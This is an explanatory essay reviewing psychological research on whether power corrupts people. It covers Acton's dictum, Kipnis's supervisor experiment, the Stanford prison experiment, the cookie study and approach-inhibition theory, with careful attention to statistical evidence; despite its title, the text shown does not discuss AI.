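# Does Power Corrupt? The Psychological Evidence and What It Implies for Control of Advanced AI

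## What would count as evidence that power corrupts?

The idea that power corrupts is old in political thought. Its best-known wording comes from the historian Lord Acton, who wrote to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman and historian of the papacy, on 5 April 1887: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Psychologists have studied the idea since the 1970s. They have put people in charge of others during experiments, asked people to recall times when they were in charge, and studied managers, officials and officers who hold real authority.

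### A letter about popes and kings

Acton had reviewed two volumes of Creighton's *History of the Papacy* for the *English Historical Review*, which Creighton edited. In a covering letter quoted in *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*, Acton called the review "the work of an enemy". First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts that Creighton printed the review but objected to it in private. The famous letter is Acton's reply to that objection.

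Creighton and Acton disagreed about how historians should judge popes and kings. Creighton's preface had asked for some allowance for people in authority. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), Acton refused, arguing that any presumption should run "against holders of power, increasing as the power increases". He thought historians had to hold rulers to the code that applied to everyone else because no court could try a medieval pope for founding the Inquisition, or Elizabeth I for asking a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart (as Acton had heard). The dictum therefore began as a rule about the burden of proof. Acton supported it with a list of wicked rulers but didn't ask how often people without authority behave as badly.

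In the letter's next sentence, Acton wrote that "great men are almost always bad men," even when they have influence and no authority, and that authority corrupts them further. On this view, authority accounts for only part of their badness, and the rest comes from the men themselves. Creighton replied four days later and conceded that the morality of men in power is usually lower than that of the mass of men. But he described rulers as "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and constrained by the institutions they represented. An essay in Eliohs, an online library of historical writing, notes that Acton's thesis could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn one, since a ruler corrupted by office is partly its victim.

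### Four claims in one sentence

Corruption here means a change for the worse, caused by holding power, in how a person treats or regards others. This is broader than bribery. Applied strictly, the definition fits only one of the claims people make when they repeat Acton's words.

Power may change its holders, so that people who would otherwise have behaved decently behave worse, or it may reveal what they were already like. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the research for management scholars, explain the second possibility using the psychological concept of a "weak" situation, one that puts little pressure on people to act in any particular way. Power frees its holders from other people's pressure, so their own traits show more. On this account, the average powerful person might behave no worse than anyone else, but behavior would vary more among powerful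 people.

The claim that worse people seek or win power goes back at least to Plato, who wanted to keep people out of office if they would be tempted to use it for themselves. This is a selection effect, meaning that the powerful differ from others because of who gains power, regardless of whether power also changes them. *Cheating at the Top* (2021) predicts that, if this effect exists, dishonesty should be more strongly linked to power where people push or compete their way up than where posts rotate.

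Finally, the word "absolute" may mean that conduct worsens by degrees as power grows, or only that equally flawed people do more damage when they have more power. A finance minister, for example, can steal more than an equally dishonest village clerk. Only the claim about conduct needs psychological evidence, and most studies cannot supply it. In *The Psychological Experience of Middle-Power in Social Hierarchies*, Anicich (2016) reviewed more than 550 studies of hierarchy and found that 94.6 percent of the designs looked only at the top and bottom, which cannot show whether conduct worsens steadily with power or more sharply at some levels.

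| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power changes its holders | People who receive power by chance come to behave worse than people who do not, when both have the same opportunity | Their conduct and attitudes stay as they were |
| Power reveals character | Traits that researchers measure beforehand predict who abuses power, and the gap between selfish and decent people widens once they have it | Selfish and decent people shift by the same amount in the same direction |
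| Worse people seek or win power | Future holders already behave worse than others before they take office | Future holders and everyone else look alike beforehand |
| More power makes conduct worse | Conduct worsens step by step over several levels of power | Conduct levels off or improves towards the top |

Simply comparing powerful people with everyone else cannot distinguish between these claims. Suppose a survey found that 12 percent of mayors had taken a bribe, against 4 percent of other townspeople. Every claim in the table predicts that difference. Opportunity alone would also produce it, since people rarely offer bribes to someone who has no favors to give.

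### What power is, and what it is not

In most of this research, power means having more control over the resources or outcomes other people depend on than they have over the ones you depend on. The usual short definition, from Magee and Galinsky's *Social Hierarchy* (2008), is "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". A manager who picks the team for a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want to join it, and less over any who could find similar work elsewhere.

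Some scholars think defining power as control of resources is too narrow. Sturm and Antonakis prefer to define it as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others, because a charismatic leader can do that without controlling anybody's pay. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, replies that anyone who can get their way with unwilling people must control something those people want, even if it is only approval. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, argue that the resource definition captures the visible power to win open conflicts but misses the power to decide which issues come up at all, or to shape what people regard as natural. This objection is fair, and it limits what laboratory findings can show, since they mostly concern visible power.

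*Structural power* is the power a person actually has through a role, an office or control of resources. The *sense of power* is how powerful that person feels. The two can differ. Tost cites research on people who hold structural power but feel powerless, and *It's All About Power* describes the opposite case, an employee who makes the decisions in a negotiation without any formal position. *Power in everyday life* measured both by asking people to report on their situation during ordinary days, and almost half reported being in a high-power position. Position and feeling were strongly related, but each had its own effects on mood, thinking and relationships. The feeling depended more on a person's role at the moment than on stable differences between people. An experiment that changes only the sense of power may therefore miss some effects of structural power.

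*Status* is the respect and esteem that others give a person. Tost imagines a high-status teammate, Pat, who tells another teammate, Sandy, to do something Sandy would rather not do. Pat has power over Sandy only if Sandy wants Pat's approval or the team's, because Pat then controls something Sandy values. Otherwise, Pat has status without power. Sturm and Antonakis report a study by Blader and Chen in which people with status treated others more fairly and people with power treated others less fairly. A comparison of high and low ranks that mixes status with power could therefore find no difference.

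Power is also relative. Overbeck (2010) points out in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power* that the same person may dominate one relationship and depend on somebody else in another. Overbeck complains that psychologists have often studied power "as if it were absolute", with one party wholly dependent and the other free of obligations. But people in positions of power may see themselves as tightly constrained, and Creighton had said much the same of popes.

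### Three ways of studying it

In *role assignment*, an experimenter randomly makes some people bosses and others subordinates. The two groups are therefore alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them cannot come from who wanted power. Sturm and Antonakis recommend a version from economics, the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split real money with a passive player. The experimenter can then increase the decider's power by adding passive players or widening the choices. Role assignment is the cleanest test of whether power affects conduct, but it has two weaknesses. The power is small, and too brief for anyone to get used to. And a boss who takes more may simply have had more chances to take, unless the experimenter also gives everyone an identical task. To learn whether power reveals character, the experimenter has to measure character first.

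*Power priming* tries to make people feel powerful or powerless for a moment. Galinsky et al. (2003), in *From power to action*, assumed that most people have had power at some time, so a memory might bring the experience back. *Power shapes power construal* used typical instructions, asking participants to spend at least a minute, and at least 50 words, describing a moment when they controlled resources or could evaluate others, or a moment when they could not. Other researchers have had people unscramble sentences that contain words about power, or sit in a high-status person's chair. Priming is inexpensive, and its advantage over role assignment is that both groups do the same task with the same means. But it gives nobody any power, so at best it isolates the sense of power. Critics also suspect that participants guess the purpose and play along, which psychologists call a demand effect.

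The remaining method is to *measure people who hold real power*, such as managers, officers and elected politicians. The stakes are real, and the power can last for years. The weakness is selection, because these posts aren't assigned at random. Close elections partly address this, since a candidate who wins by a handful of votes probably resembles one who loses by a handful. *De Jure versus De Facto Transparency* (Jeong, Shenoy and Zimmermann, 2023) used close elections to study an Indian public-works scheme that posts every spell of work online. In the year after a close election, winners received three times as many paid workdays as losers or typical villagers. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) found that the assets of Indian state politicians grew 3 to 5 percent faster a year than those of runners-up, including in close contests, and that the gap was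 wider for ministers.

Both results are good evidence that winning office leads to private gain. They do not establish that office changed anyone's character, because the losers had no scheme to take money from and no ministry through which to sell favours. If they had won, they might have done the same immediately. The larger gains of ministers fit the idea that more power does more harm, though governments do not choose ministers at random.

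### Reading the numbers

Suppose an experimenter draws lots to make 100 people bosses and 100 people subordinates. Each person then privately divides $10 between themselves and a stranger. Bosses keep $6.00 on average and subordinates keep $5.20. The standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary around the average, is $2.00 in both groups.

The *standardised difference*, *d*, is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Here it is (6.00 − 5.20) / 2.00 = 0.40. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.40, the two groups still overlap a great deal. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a boss picked at random keeps more than a subordinate picked at random about 61 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

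The *correlation*, *r*, measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), or about 0.20 here. Researchers use *r* mostly when power varies by degree, as with rank in a company.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an *odds ratio*. Suppose everyone then reports a quiz score that the experimenter can secretly check, and 30 of the 100 bosses and 20 of the 100 subordinates inflate theirs. The odds of cheating are 30 to 70 for bosses and 20 to 80 for subordinates, so the odds ratio is (30/70) / (20/80) = 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Bosses were 1.5 times as likely to cheat as subordinates, not 1.7 times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities.

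Another 200 people would give somewhat different numbers. A 95 percent *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 such experiments. For the money, the interval around *d* is 0.12 to 0.68, so some difference is likely but its size is uncertain. For the cheating, the interval is about 0.9 to 3.3. It includes 1, which would mean no difference, so we cannot rule out that power had no effect, even though ten more bosses cheated. In one published study, *The Source of Power Matters*, men in a military setting imagined a woman who ranked either below or above them. Those who imagined the lower-ranking woman felt more powerful at that moment, with a *d* of 0.47 and an interval of 0.21 to 0.73. The two groups did not differ in their general sense of power.

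A *direct replication* repeats an earlier study with the same method to see whether the result recurs. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* argues that even switching from one kind of memory task to another disqualifies a study as a direct replication, because the tasks may bring up different thoughts. Sample size also matters. *When those who know do share*, a paper on whether power makes people withhold information, followed an experiment on 185 people with two repeats, on 323 and 547.

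*Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis, sample size and analysis before collecting any data, so that researchers cannot later pick whichever of many results looks interesting. *Publication bias* means that positive results are published more often than null ones, which can badly distort the published evidence when studies are small. Suppose the true *d* is 0.2, and many laboratories test for it with 20 people in each group. A study of that size passes the usual test of statistical significance only if it finds a *d* of about 0.64 or more. If journals publish only those studies, the published average will be more than three times the true value, and adding more studies from the same journals will not correct it.

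## What do ordinary people do when an experiment gives them authority over others?

In 1972 the American psychologist David Kipnis published "Does Power Corrupt?", an early attempt to answer Acton's question with an experiment. Kipnis gave some students the power to reward and punish workers, gave others the same job without that power, and compared how the two groups came to view the workers.

### Kipnis's supervisors

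MacLellan (2013) describes Kipnis's experiment and tries to repeat it in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, an honours thesis from Saint Mary's University in Halifax. Kipnis recruited 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated company. Half of the students received institutional powers, including the ability to raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer the worker. The other half had to rely on persuasion. The students supervised from a distance, so they could not see that the workers did not exist. Kipnis had fixed the workers' output in advance, so both groups judged the same performance.

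Every student in the experiment was a supervisor, and the two groups differed only in the powers they had. Any difference in the results therefore comes from control over other people's pay and jobs, not from the title of supervisor.

The supervisors with powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion alone in only 32 (16 percent). The other supervisors relied on persuasion every time, but they had nothing else to use, so the design partly guarantees the contrast. Offering a raise for better work is also not corrupt. Still, the first group used persuasion alone strikingly rarely, given that they could have tried it without giving anything up.

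The supervisors' later opinions of their workers are more relevant to Acton's claim. Kipnis asked about the workers' abilities and value to the company, and whether the supervisors would rehire them or recommend them for promotion. Supervisors with powers gave lower ratings for the same output. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation, while those with powers tended to credit something external, such as the pay they controlled. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, 35 percent of the supervisors with powers were interested, compared with 79 percent of those without.

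With 14 students in each group, those percentages amount to about 5 and 11 people. The odds of wanting to meet a worker were 6.6 times as high among supervisors without powers, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2 to 35, so the true difference could be small or very large. Groups this small also limit what the ratings can show, because only a *d* of about 0.78 or more would be statistically significant. The 198 attempts are weaker evidence than 198 independent observations would be, because the same 14 people made them.

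MacLellan also raises a worry about who took part. In a 1973 study, MBA students scored higher than managers on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people, so people other than business students may react less strongly to the same powers. This trait can't explain why Kipnis's two groups differed, though, since both consisted of business students.

### The "metamorphic effects" of power

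Kipnis went on to argue that power changes its holders through a series of steps, and called the result the "metamorphic effects" of power:

1. A person gains control of something others care about, such as their pay.
2. The person starts to use it, and turns from persuasion to stronger tactics such as orders, rewards and threats.
3. When the others comply, the power-holder concludes that the tactics caused the compliance.
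4. People who act only because someone makes them act seem to deserve little credit, so the power-holder thinks less of them.
5. The power-holder prefers to keep a distance from them.
6. The power-holder's opinion of himself or herself rises, since everything that gets done seems to be his or her own doing.

Most of the argument rests on the third step. Suppose a manager asks an employee to stay late, and the employee agrees. If the manager could only ask, the manager learns that the employee is willing. If the manager could have sacked the employee for refusing, the reason for the agreement is unclear, and the manager may never find out that the employee would have stayed anyway. This can happen through an ordinary mistake about causes, even if the manager isn't greedy or cruel. Approach-inhibition theory, a later account of power, starts instead with how power changes people's responses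 to rewards and threats.

The 1972 results fit the chain as far as the fifth step. Among the supervisors with powers, those who tried more often to influence their workers also rated the workers' worth lower. However, a supervisor who already had a low opinion of a worker would have had reason to push harder, so the low opinion may have come first. The results did not support the sixth step, because Kipnis found no difference in self-esteem between supervisors with powers and those without, although MacLellan cites a 2007 study in which power and self-esteem rose together.

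In 1976 Kipnis and three colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in marriages and among women who employed household help. People who had more control, or who used stronger tactics to get their way, tended to think less of their spouse or employee. These are correlations within existing relationships, so selection effects could explain them. For example, a domineering husband may have had a low opinion of his wife before he began to make all the decisions. Sturm and Antonakis make the same criticism of much fieldwork on power.

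MacLellan summarises a 1980 study in which Kipnis and two other colleagues found that people used reasoned argument most often on their superiors, less often on co-workers and least often on subordinates. That fits the second step, though a boss who gives a routine instruction may see no need to argue for it. Kipnis reported in 1993 that leaders who used more autocratic methods were less likely to see their subordinates as self-motivated. This supports the third step, but it doesn't show whether the methods led to the belief or the reverse.

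### An attempt to repeat the experiment

In *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?*, Galinsky, Turek and colleagues (2024) counted 59 papers with experiments on power from 2001 to 2005 and 412 from 2016 to 2020. But in 2013 MacLellan searched for a replication of Kipnis's study and found none. MacLellan also wrote to a group of specialists, including Deborah Gruenfeld, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Jennifer Overbeck, and none of them knew of a published one.

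MacLellan therefore ran a small pilot with four MBA students and three students of international development. Each participant was told that two workers in an adjacent room were solving a Sudoku puzzle in three-minute rounds. After the first and second rounds, the participant emailed each worker to motivate them. As in 1972, the workers did not exist. Four participants had the power to promise a $2 bonus, deduct $2 or threaten to, and threaten to fire a worker. The other three could only use persuasion.

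The seven participants made a total of 28 attempts at influence, and MacLellan counted two uses of power, one in each group. Both were threats of punishment, so one came from a participant who had no authority to carry it out. MacLellan compared this with Kipnis's supervisors, who had used their powers in 84 percent of their attempts, and suggested that standards of acceptable management had changed in the 40 years between the studies.

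But that comparison leaves out the raises. All four participants with powers offered their workers the $2 bonus for better performance, which was the first power on their list. Kipnis counted a raise as a use of institutional power. MacLellan's participants were willing to use power but reluctant to punish, which is a narrower and more encouraging finding than a general reluctance to use power.

MacLellan also found no significant difference between the groups in how they rated the workers or themselves. This means very little, because with four people in one group and three in the other, *d* would have had to be about 2 to be significant. Three of the seven participants openly questioned whether the workers existed. All seven received the same $10 gift card however well the workers did, whereas a real manager usually has a stake in the result. MacLellan recommended changing this before anyone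 ran a larger study. The pilot therefore gives little reason either to trust Kipnis's findings on contempt and distance or to abandon them.

### Lower marks for others, higher marks for oneself

*Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?* (Georgesen and Harris, 1998), a statistical synthesis (meta-analysis) of many studies of performance ratings, found that as people's power increased, they rated others more negatively and themselves more positively. The first result agrees with Kipnis. The second gives some support to his sixth step, which his own experiment did not support, although a high opinion of one's own performance is not quite the same as self-esteem.

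Georgesen and Harris also examined what made the effect larger or smaller, and found that differences in research method mattered most. An average across such studies is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in any particular workplace. Their review appeared well before preregistration became common in psychology, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

A low rating can be fair. Part of a manager's job is to notice mistakes, and people who aren't responsible for the outcome can more easily be generous. To show that power distorts judgment, a researcher needs an independent measure of how well the work was done. Kipnis came close by keeping the workers' output the same for all supervisors. His results show that giving supervisors powers lowered their ratings, but not whether supervisors with or without those powers judged the workers more accurately.

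Some evidence suggests that power can instead make people more attentive. Overbeck and Park (2001) assigned participants to play professors or students and had them exchange emails about a meeting. By MacLellan's account, the professors later remembered more details of the exchange than the students did. People in charge may pay closer attention because they feel responsible for how a conversation turns out. Overbeck and Park also suggested that a real professor may seem inattentive partly because one professor has to keep track of many students, in which case some of the neglect that people blame on power comes from the number of subordinates.

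### Managers and assistants

Besides judging subordinates' work, a power-holder might come to see them as lesser people. Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013) tested this in *Less power = less human?* by randomly assigning roles to about 300 psychology students at the University of Colorado Boulder.

In the first experiment, pairs of students worked together on a mock hiring decision. One student, the assistant, read the résumés and listed each applicant's strengths and weaknesses. The other, the manager, read the list and chose whom to hire. In the second experiment, one student proposed how to split a pot of money with another. The proposer's power was limited because the other student could refuse the offer, leaving both with nothing.

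Afterwards the students rated each other on 40 traits. Some, such as ambitious, imaginative, frivolous and insecure, are traits people regard as uniquely human. Others, such as friendly, timid and passive, could also describe a pet. In both experiments, students in the more powerful role saw fewer uniquely human traits in their partners than their partners saw in them. Psychologists call this dehumanization, but that is a strong word for thinking of an assistant as a little less ambitious or imaginative.

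Each experiment compared the powerful member of a pair with the less powerful one, so a difference in ratings could mean either that managers saw assistants as less human or that assistants saw managers as more human. Gwinn acknowledged this problem in the University of Colorado Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013), saying, "We don't know whose perception is being affected." A comparison group of students working as equals would have shown which ratings had changed.

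The managers also had a chance to look decisive and ambitious because they made the final choice, while the assistants just filled in a list. Some of the gap in ratings may come from what each student saw the other doing, in which case anyone watching the pair might have seen a similar gap.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Power on Humanity*, studied the subordinate's perspective. In one of their experiments, participants arrived in pairs and filled in a personality questionnaire. The experimenter told them that their answers had decided who would lead a building task and who would follow, but the roles were assigned at random. The leader would direct the work and then evaluate the subordinate by any standard they chose, and that evaluation would determine how the two divided 30 yuan. Before the task began, both participants rated themselves on 20 traits and guessed how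 the other person saw them.

The subordinates saw themselves as less human than the leaders saw themselves, and they expected the leader to see them as less human too. They expected this mostly for uniquely human traits, the kind that Gwinn's managers had been slower to see in their assistants. No work had yet taken place, so the role alone produced the difference. People who think less of themselves after learning that they are subordinates may act more passively, and a manager who calls them unimaginative may be describing behavior that the hierarchy helped to produce. Power would still be doing harm, but not only by changing how the manager thinks.

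Researchers have given this possibility little attention. Feenstra (2021) reviewed 339 studies of the interpersonal effects of power and found that most were about how power-holders attend to and act towards subordinates or others in general.

### The Stanford prison experiment

The Stanford prison experiment is the best-known demonstration that power corrupts, but one of the least useful. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison on campus. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, refused them the toilet and forced them to sleep on concrete. Zimbardo had planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped it after six days. In the standard account, power turned ordinary young men into tyrants.

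However, Zimbardo played the prison superintendent and explicitly told the guards to gain control over the prisoners, as the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman points out in a Scientific American opinion piece, *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment*. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier later went through the experiment's archives and interviewed participants. His 2019 article, *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, reported that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that nobody had told them they were subjects themselves. In one recording, the student who played the warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Guards coached in this way may have been harsh because they thought it was their job to help the experiment along, which would make their behavior a demand effect or simply obedience to the people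 in charge.

The volunteers may have been unusual as well. Kaufman cites research from 2007 in which people who answered an advertisement for a study of "prison life" scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy. This makes the guards a poor guide to what most people would do, though it cannot explain why they behaved differently from the prisoners, because Zimbardo assigned the roles at random.

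Even so, the guards did not all behave alike. Some were cruel, others offered to run errands to get away from the cruelty, and a few did favors for the prisoners. This fits the idea that power reveals character at least as well as the idea that it changes people. But the experiment provides only limited support for either idea, because there was only one prison. The guards watched and influenced one another, and a single domineering guard could affect how all the others behaved, so the experiment is closer to one observation than to a dozen independent ones.

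When the BBC staged a similar study, the guards were uneasy about their role, and the prisoners banded together and overthrew them. An ethics committee monitored the study throughout, and the prisoners had heard at the start that they might become guards. The two studies differed in too many ways to tell which difference kept the BBC's guards from turning cruel, but random assignment to the role of guard was not enough to make them tyrants.

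## How is power thought to change feeling, thought and behaviour?

Kipnis traced the effects of power to a mistake about other people. In his account, supervisors who can punish their workers stop believing that anyone works hard by choice. Most later research starts instead from the power-holder's own feelings and impulses. In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) argued that power makes people pursue rewards and act freely, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. This approach-inhibition theory soon became the standard framework for experiments on power.

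### Rewards, threats and restraint

The theory is that power shifts the balance between two tendencies everyone has. *Approach* is the tendency to go after rewards and opportunities, and *inhibition* is the tendency to look out for punishment and to stop when it seems likely. Keltner and colleagues define power as the capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources, or by punishing. People with this capacity get more of what they want, and few others can interfere, so approach dominates. People without it have less, depend on others' goodwill and risk punishment if they misjudge a situation, so inhibition dominates.

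If the theory is right, a manager in a meeting with a junior employee will be in a better mood than the employee and will notice the chance of winning a new contract more than the risk of losing an old one. The manager will form opinions quickly, by habit or snap judgment, and will be more likely to interrupt, tell a joke or reach for the last biscuit. The employee will be more anxious, will notice the manager's frown, and will think carefully before speaking.

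Keltner and colleagues set out these predictions in twelve propositions, ten of them in pairs, with one proposition for high power and one for low. In one pair, they propose that power makes people see others as a means to their own ends, and that a lack of power makes people see themselves as a means to someone else's.

The last two propositions concern only people with power. The eleventh is that power makes their social behavior more consistent and coherent. The twelfth, the closest to Acton's claim, is that power makes socially inappropriate behavior more likely. If power lets people act on their own inclinations, a naturally courteous person should become more reliably courteous, yet the twelfth proposition predicts more rudeness. Both can be true if most people have rude or greedy impulses that they usually suppress for fear of the consequences. Removing that fear would then make the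 average person behave worse, even if a few behaved better. "Inappropriate" is also much milder than "corrupt", since it covers bad table manners as well as harassment.

Keltner and colleagues also expected the effects of power to depend on how stable it is, on how accountable its holder is, and on differences between individuals and cultures. Instability and accountability matter because they expose powerful people to threats again. A minister who may lose office next month has reason to be careful, and so does an official who must justify every decision to an auditor. Individuals and cultures differ in what people want to do when nothing stops them, and in how much restraint they expect from the powerful.

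### The first tests

Much of the early evidence was correlational. In one line of research, US Supreme Court justices showed less complex thinking about policy options when the court was unanimous than when they were in a majority facing dissent. Power might explain this, but so might the absence of dissent to answer, and experiments were needed to separate the two explanations.

Keltner and colleagues circulated the theory as a Stanford working paper in 2000, so a test of it could appear before the journal article. Cameron Anderson, who helped develop the theory, published that test with Jennifer Berdahl in 2002. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues summarise some of its results in *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (2008). People with power underestimated how much negative emotion their subordinates felt towards them, and subordinates overestimated how much their bosses felt towards them.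 These opposite errors fit the prediction that power makes threats less noticeable. People with power were also more likely to report expressing their true attitudes.

In 2003, Galinsky et al. tested whether power makes people more ready to act, even when the action has nothing to do with their power. In their first experiment, 32 students and university staff filled in a leadership questionnaire. The experimenter told some of them that their answers made them best suited to manage a Lego-building task, with control over the work, the evaluations and a $15 bonus, but had actually assigned the roles at random. Before the building began, everyone played a hand of simulated blackjack in which they held 16 against a dealer's 10. Players usually lose from that position, but taking another card improves their odds.

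Twelve of the 13 managers took the card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates and 10 of the 17 people in a separate group who had no role. If one more manager had declined, the difference between managers and subordinates would no longer have been statistically significant. The managers had also just heard that they were the best leaders in the room, and praise alone might make someone more willing to gamble.

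The second experiment used power priming. Each student wrote about having or lacking power, then went to a separate room where a fan was blowing straight at the chair. To reinforce the priming, students who had recalled having power first divided some lottery tickets between themselves and another participant, while the others guessed how someone with power would divide them. Sixty-nine percent of those who had recalled having power moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 42 percent of the others. Doing so was clearly disinhibited behavior, but it harmed nobody.

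The third experiment is more relevant to corruption because acting could help or hurt others. Galinsky et al. asked 155 business students to write about having power, lacking power or an ordinary day. Some students then chose how many points, up to 10 a round, to take from a shared pool that would run out if everyone took too much. Others chose how many of their own 10 points to give to a pool that would fail without contributions. If the pool survived, students with more points at the end had a better chance of winning a restaurant voucher.

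Across both tasks, students who had recalled having power took or gave an average of 6.31 points a round, compared with 5.39 for those who had described an ordinary day and 5.06 for those who had recalled lacking power. Galinsky et al. concluded that power increases action whether the action helps or harms the group. However, the difference was significant for giving (5.38 points, compared with 4.14 in the ordinary-day group and 3.84 in the low-power group) but not for taking (7.20, compared with 6.70 and 6.33). These results are too close to show that power affects giving more than taking, but they also do not establish that power makes people greedy.

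In both experiments that had a neutral group, people without power behaved much like that group, while people with power behaved differently. Having power seemed to change behavior more than lacking it did.

*Power in mixed-sex stranger interactions* (2008) studied teasing between women and men who did not know each other. In each pair, either the woman or the man had more power, or the two were equals. People with more power were less inhibited and judged their partner's emotions less accurately. People with less power were more indirect and reported more self-consciousness and anxiety.

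### The cookie study

The most popular illustration of the theory is an experiment with a plate of cookies. In *The science behind why power corrupts*, an interview with the American broadcaster PBS, Keltner (2016) described asking groups of three students to write policies for their university, with one student randomly put in charge. Halfway through, the researchers brought in five cookies. Everyone took one, and no group took the last, which left the fourth for one of the three students. Keltner said that the leader took it two-thirds of the time. If being leader had made no difference, the leader would have taken it about a third of the time. He also said that leaders were more likely to eat with their mouths open and drop crumbs on their sweaters.

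Keltner credits this study with starting the whole line of research, but nobody published it. Johnson (2021) asked about it on a question-and-answer site in *Is the story of the fourth cookie true*, and a reply traced the story to the 2003 theory paper, which cited an unpublished manuscript by Dan Ward and Keltner. Ward had the details, but Keltner lost contact with him, and the data are gone. A chart in the 2003 paper also shows men with power eating fewer cookies than men without it, which contradicts the paper's text.

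The story has also changed in the retelling. In a commencement address, the author Michael Lewis said there were four cookies instead of five, and that the leader took the extra one almost every time. Gizmodo's *Cookie-Based Research Suggests Powerful People Are Sloppier Eaters* has four cookies too, and Keltner himself has given both numbers. The number matters because with four cookies the leader takes the last one, which is ruder than taking the second-to-last.

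Comments under Johnson's question quote a similar experiment that was published, *Legitimacy Crisis?*, in which pairs of people shared three cookies. The person with more power ate 1.03 cookies on average, and the other ate 0.68. But the difference depended on whether the experimenter had explained why one person had power. Without an explanation, the averages were 1.27 and 0.45, in a comparison of about two dozen people. With an explanation, they were 0.90 and 0.77, not a significant difference. People with power may sometimes take more than their share, but the evidence for this is weaker than the famous story suggests.

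### Distance, goals or character

Other psychologists accept many of these findings but explain them differently. Joe Magee and Pamela Smith proposed in 2013 that power works through *social distance*. In their account, powerful people need others less and so feel less close to them, and people tend to think about distant things in general terms. A chief executive may therefore think about "headcount" while a team leader thinks about two colleagues with mortgages. This account fits well with Kipnis's finding that supervisors were less interested in having coffee with workers whose pay they controlled.

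Ana Guinote has argued that power sharpens people's *focus on their goals*. Power-holders notice what serves their current aim and ignore the rest, so they can be attentive or oblivious depending on the task. The details in Overbeck and Park's email experiment were useful to the "professors", which would explain why they remembered more than the "students" did.

The remaining account is that power reveals character, or *releases existing traits*, by weakening outside pressure. In their 2008 paper, Galinsky and colleagues tested this with several tasks. In one, 52 students completed word fragments. Half of the students, the power group, had fragments that formed words such as "boss" and "authority". All the students then saw example names for pastas, nuclear elements and painkillers, and invented new ones without copying any part of the examples, as instructed. In the power group, 40 percent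 of the invented names avoided the examples' typical endings, compared with 18 percent in the other group. In other experiments, people with power conformed less to the opinions of others. When negotiating, they relied more on their own cooperative or competitive leanings than on their opponent's reputation.

The accounts make different predictions about a manager who is free to divide a bonus with a team:

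| Account | What power changes | How the manager divides the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Approach-inhibition | Rewards stand out more and threats less | Managers take more on average and worry less about resentment |
| Social distance | The manager feels less close to the team | Managers apply a general rule, and one employee's hardship counts for less |
| Goal focus | The manager attends to whatever serves the current goal | Managers take more if the goal is to earn, and share more if the goal is to keep the team |
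| Release of traits | The manager's own character shows more | Selfish managers take more and generous ones take less, so the average may not change |

Many experiments cannot distinguish between these accounts. All four could explain why people with power turned off the fan. They may have done so because it was uncomfortable, because the experimenter's opinion mattered less to them, because it got in the way of the task, or because anyone would have wanted it off.

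The experiment with the shared pools is more informative. Students in the power condition gave more and took more, although only the giving result was significant. A general push towards action fits this pattern best. A focus on winning the voucher should have reduced giving, and a focus on saving the pool should have reduced taking. The idea that power releases people's traits also doesn't obviously explain why average giving rose.

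The release account has separate support from evidence on how much people vary. Galinsky et al. cite a 2002 experiment in which members of high-power groups differed more from one another than members of low-power groups did. The idea that power simply pushes people towards action would not predict this, but the theory's eleventh proposition nearly does, so the two accounts overlap. Researchers who report only averages will miss the difference between the accounts.

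### Twenty years of results combined

*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) is the first meta-analysis of the theory's predictions as a whole. It combines 1,712 effects from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants. Overall, the results supported the theory. Power was associated with better moods, more attention to rewards, more automatic thinking and less inhibited behavior, and a lack of power was associated with the opposites. As in the early experiments, the links with approach were stronger than those with inhibition.

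Sabey and colleagues also examined how power might lead to behavior. Attention, thought and emotion each explained part of the connection, with emotion explaining the most. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business), Sabey says researchers had tended to see power as mainly affecting how people think. People with power felt more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without it felt more fear, nervousness and distress, and these feelings predicted their behavior better than their thoughts did.

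This finding about emotion is less secure than the overall pattern. A cheerful person may both feel more powerful and act more boldly, so the statistics could look the same even if power had no effect on mood. Galinsky et al. asked the students in the shared-pool experiment about their mood, and those who had recalled having power felt no better than the rest, although they had acted more. This is weak evidence against the emotional explanation, because it rests on one question asked after the task. The averages may also be too high, because of publication bias and because some priming experiments have not replicated.

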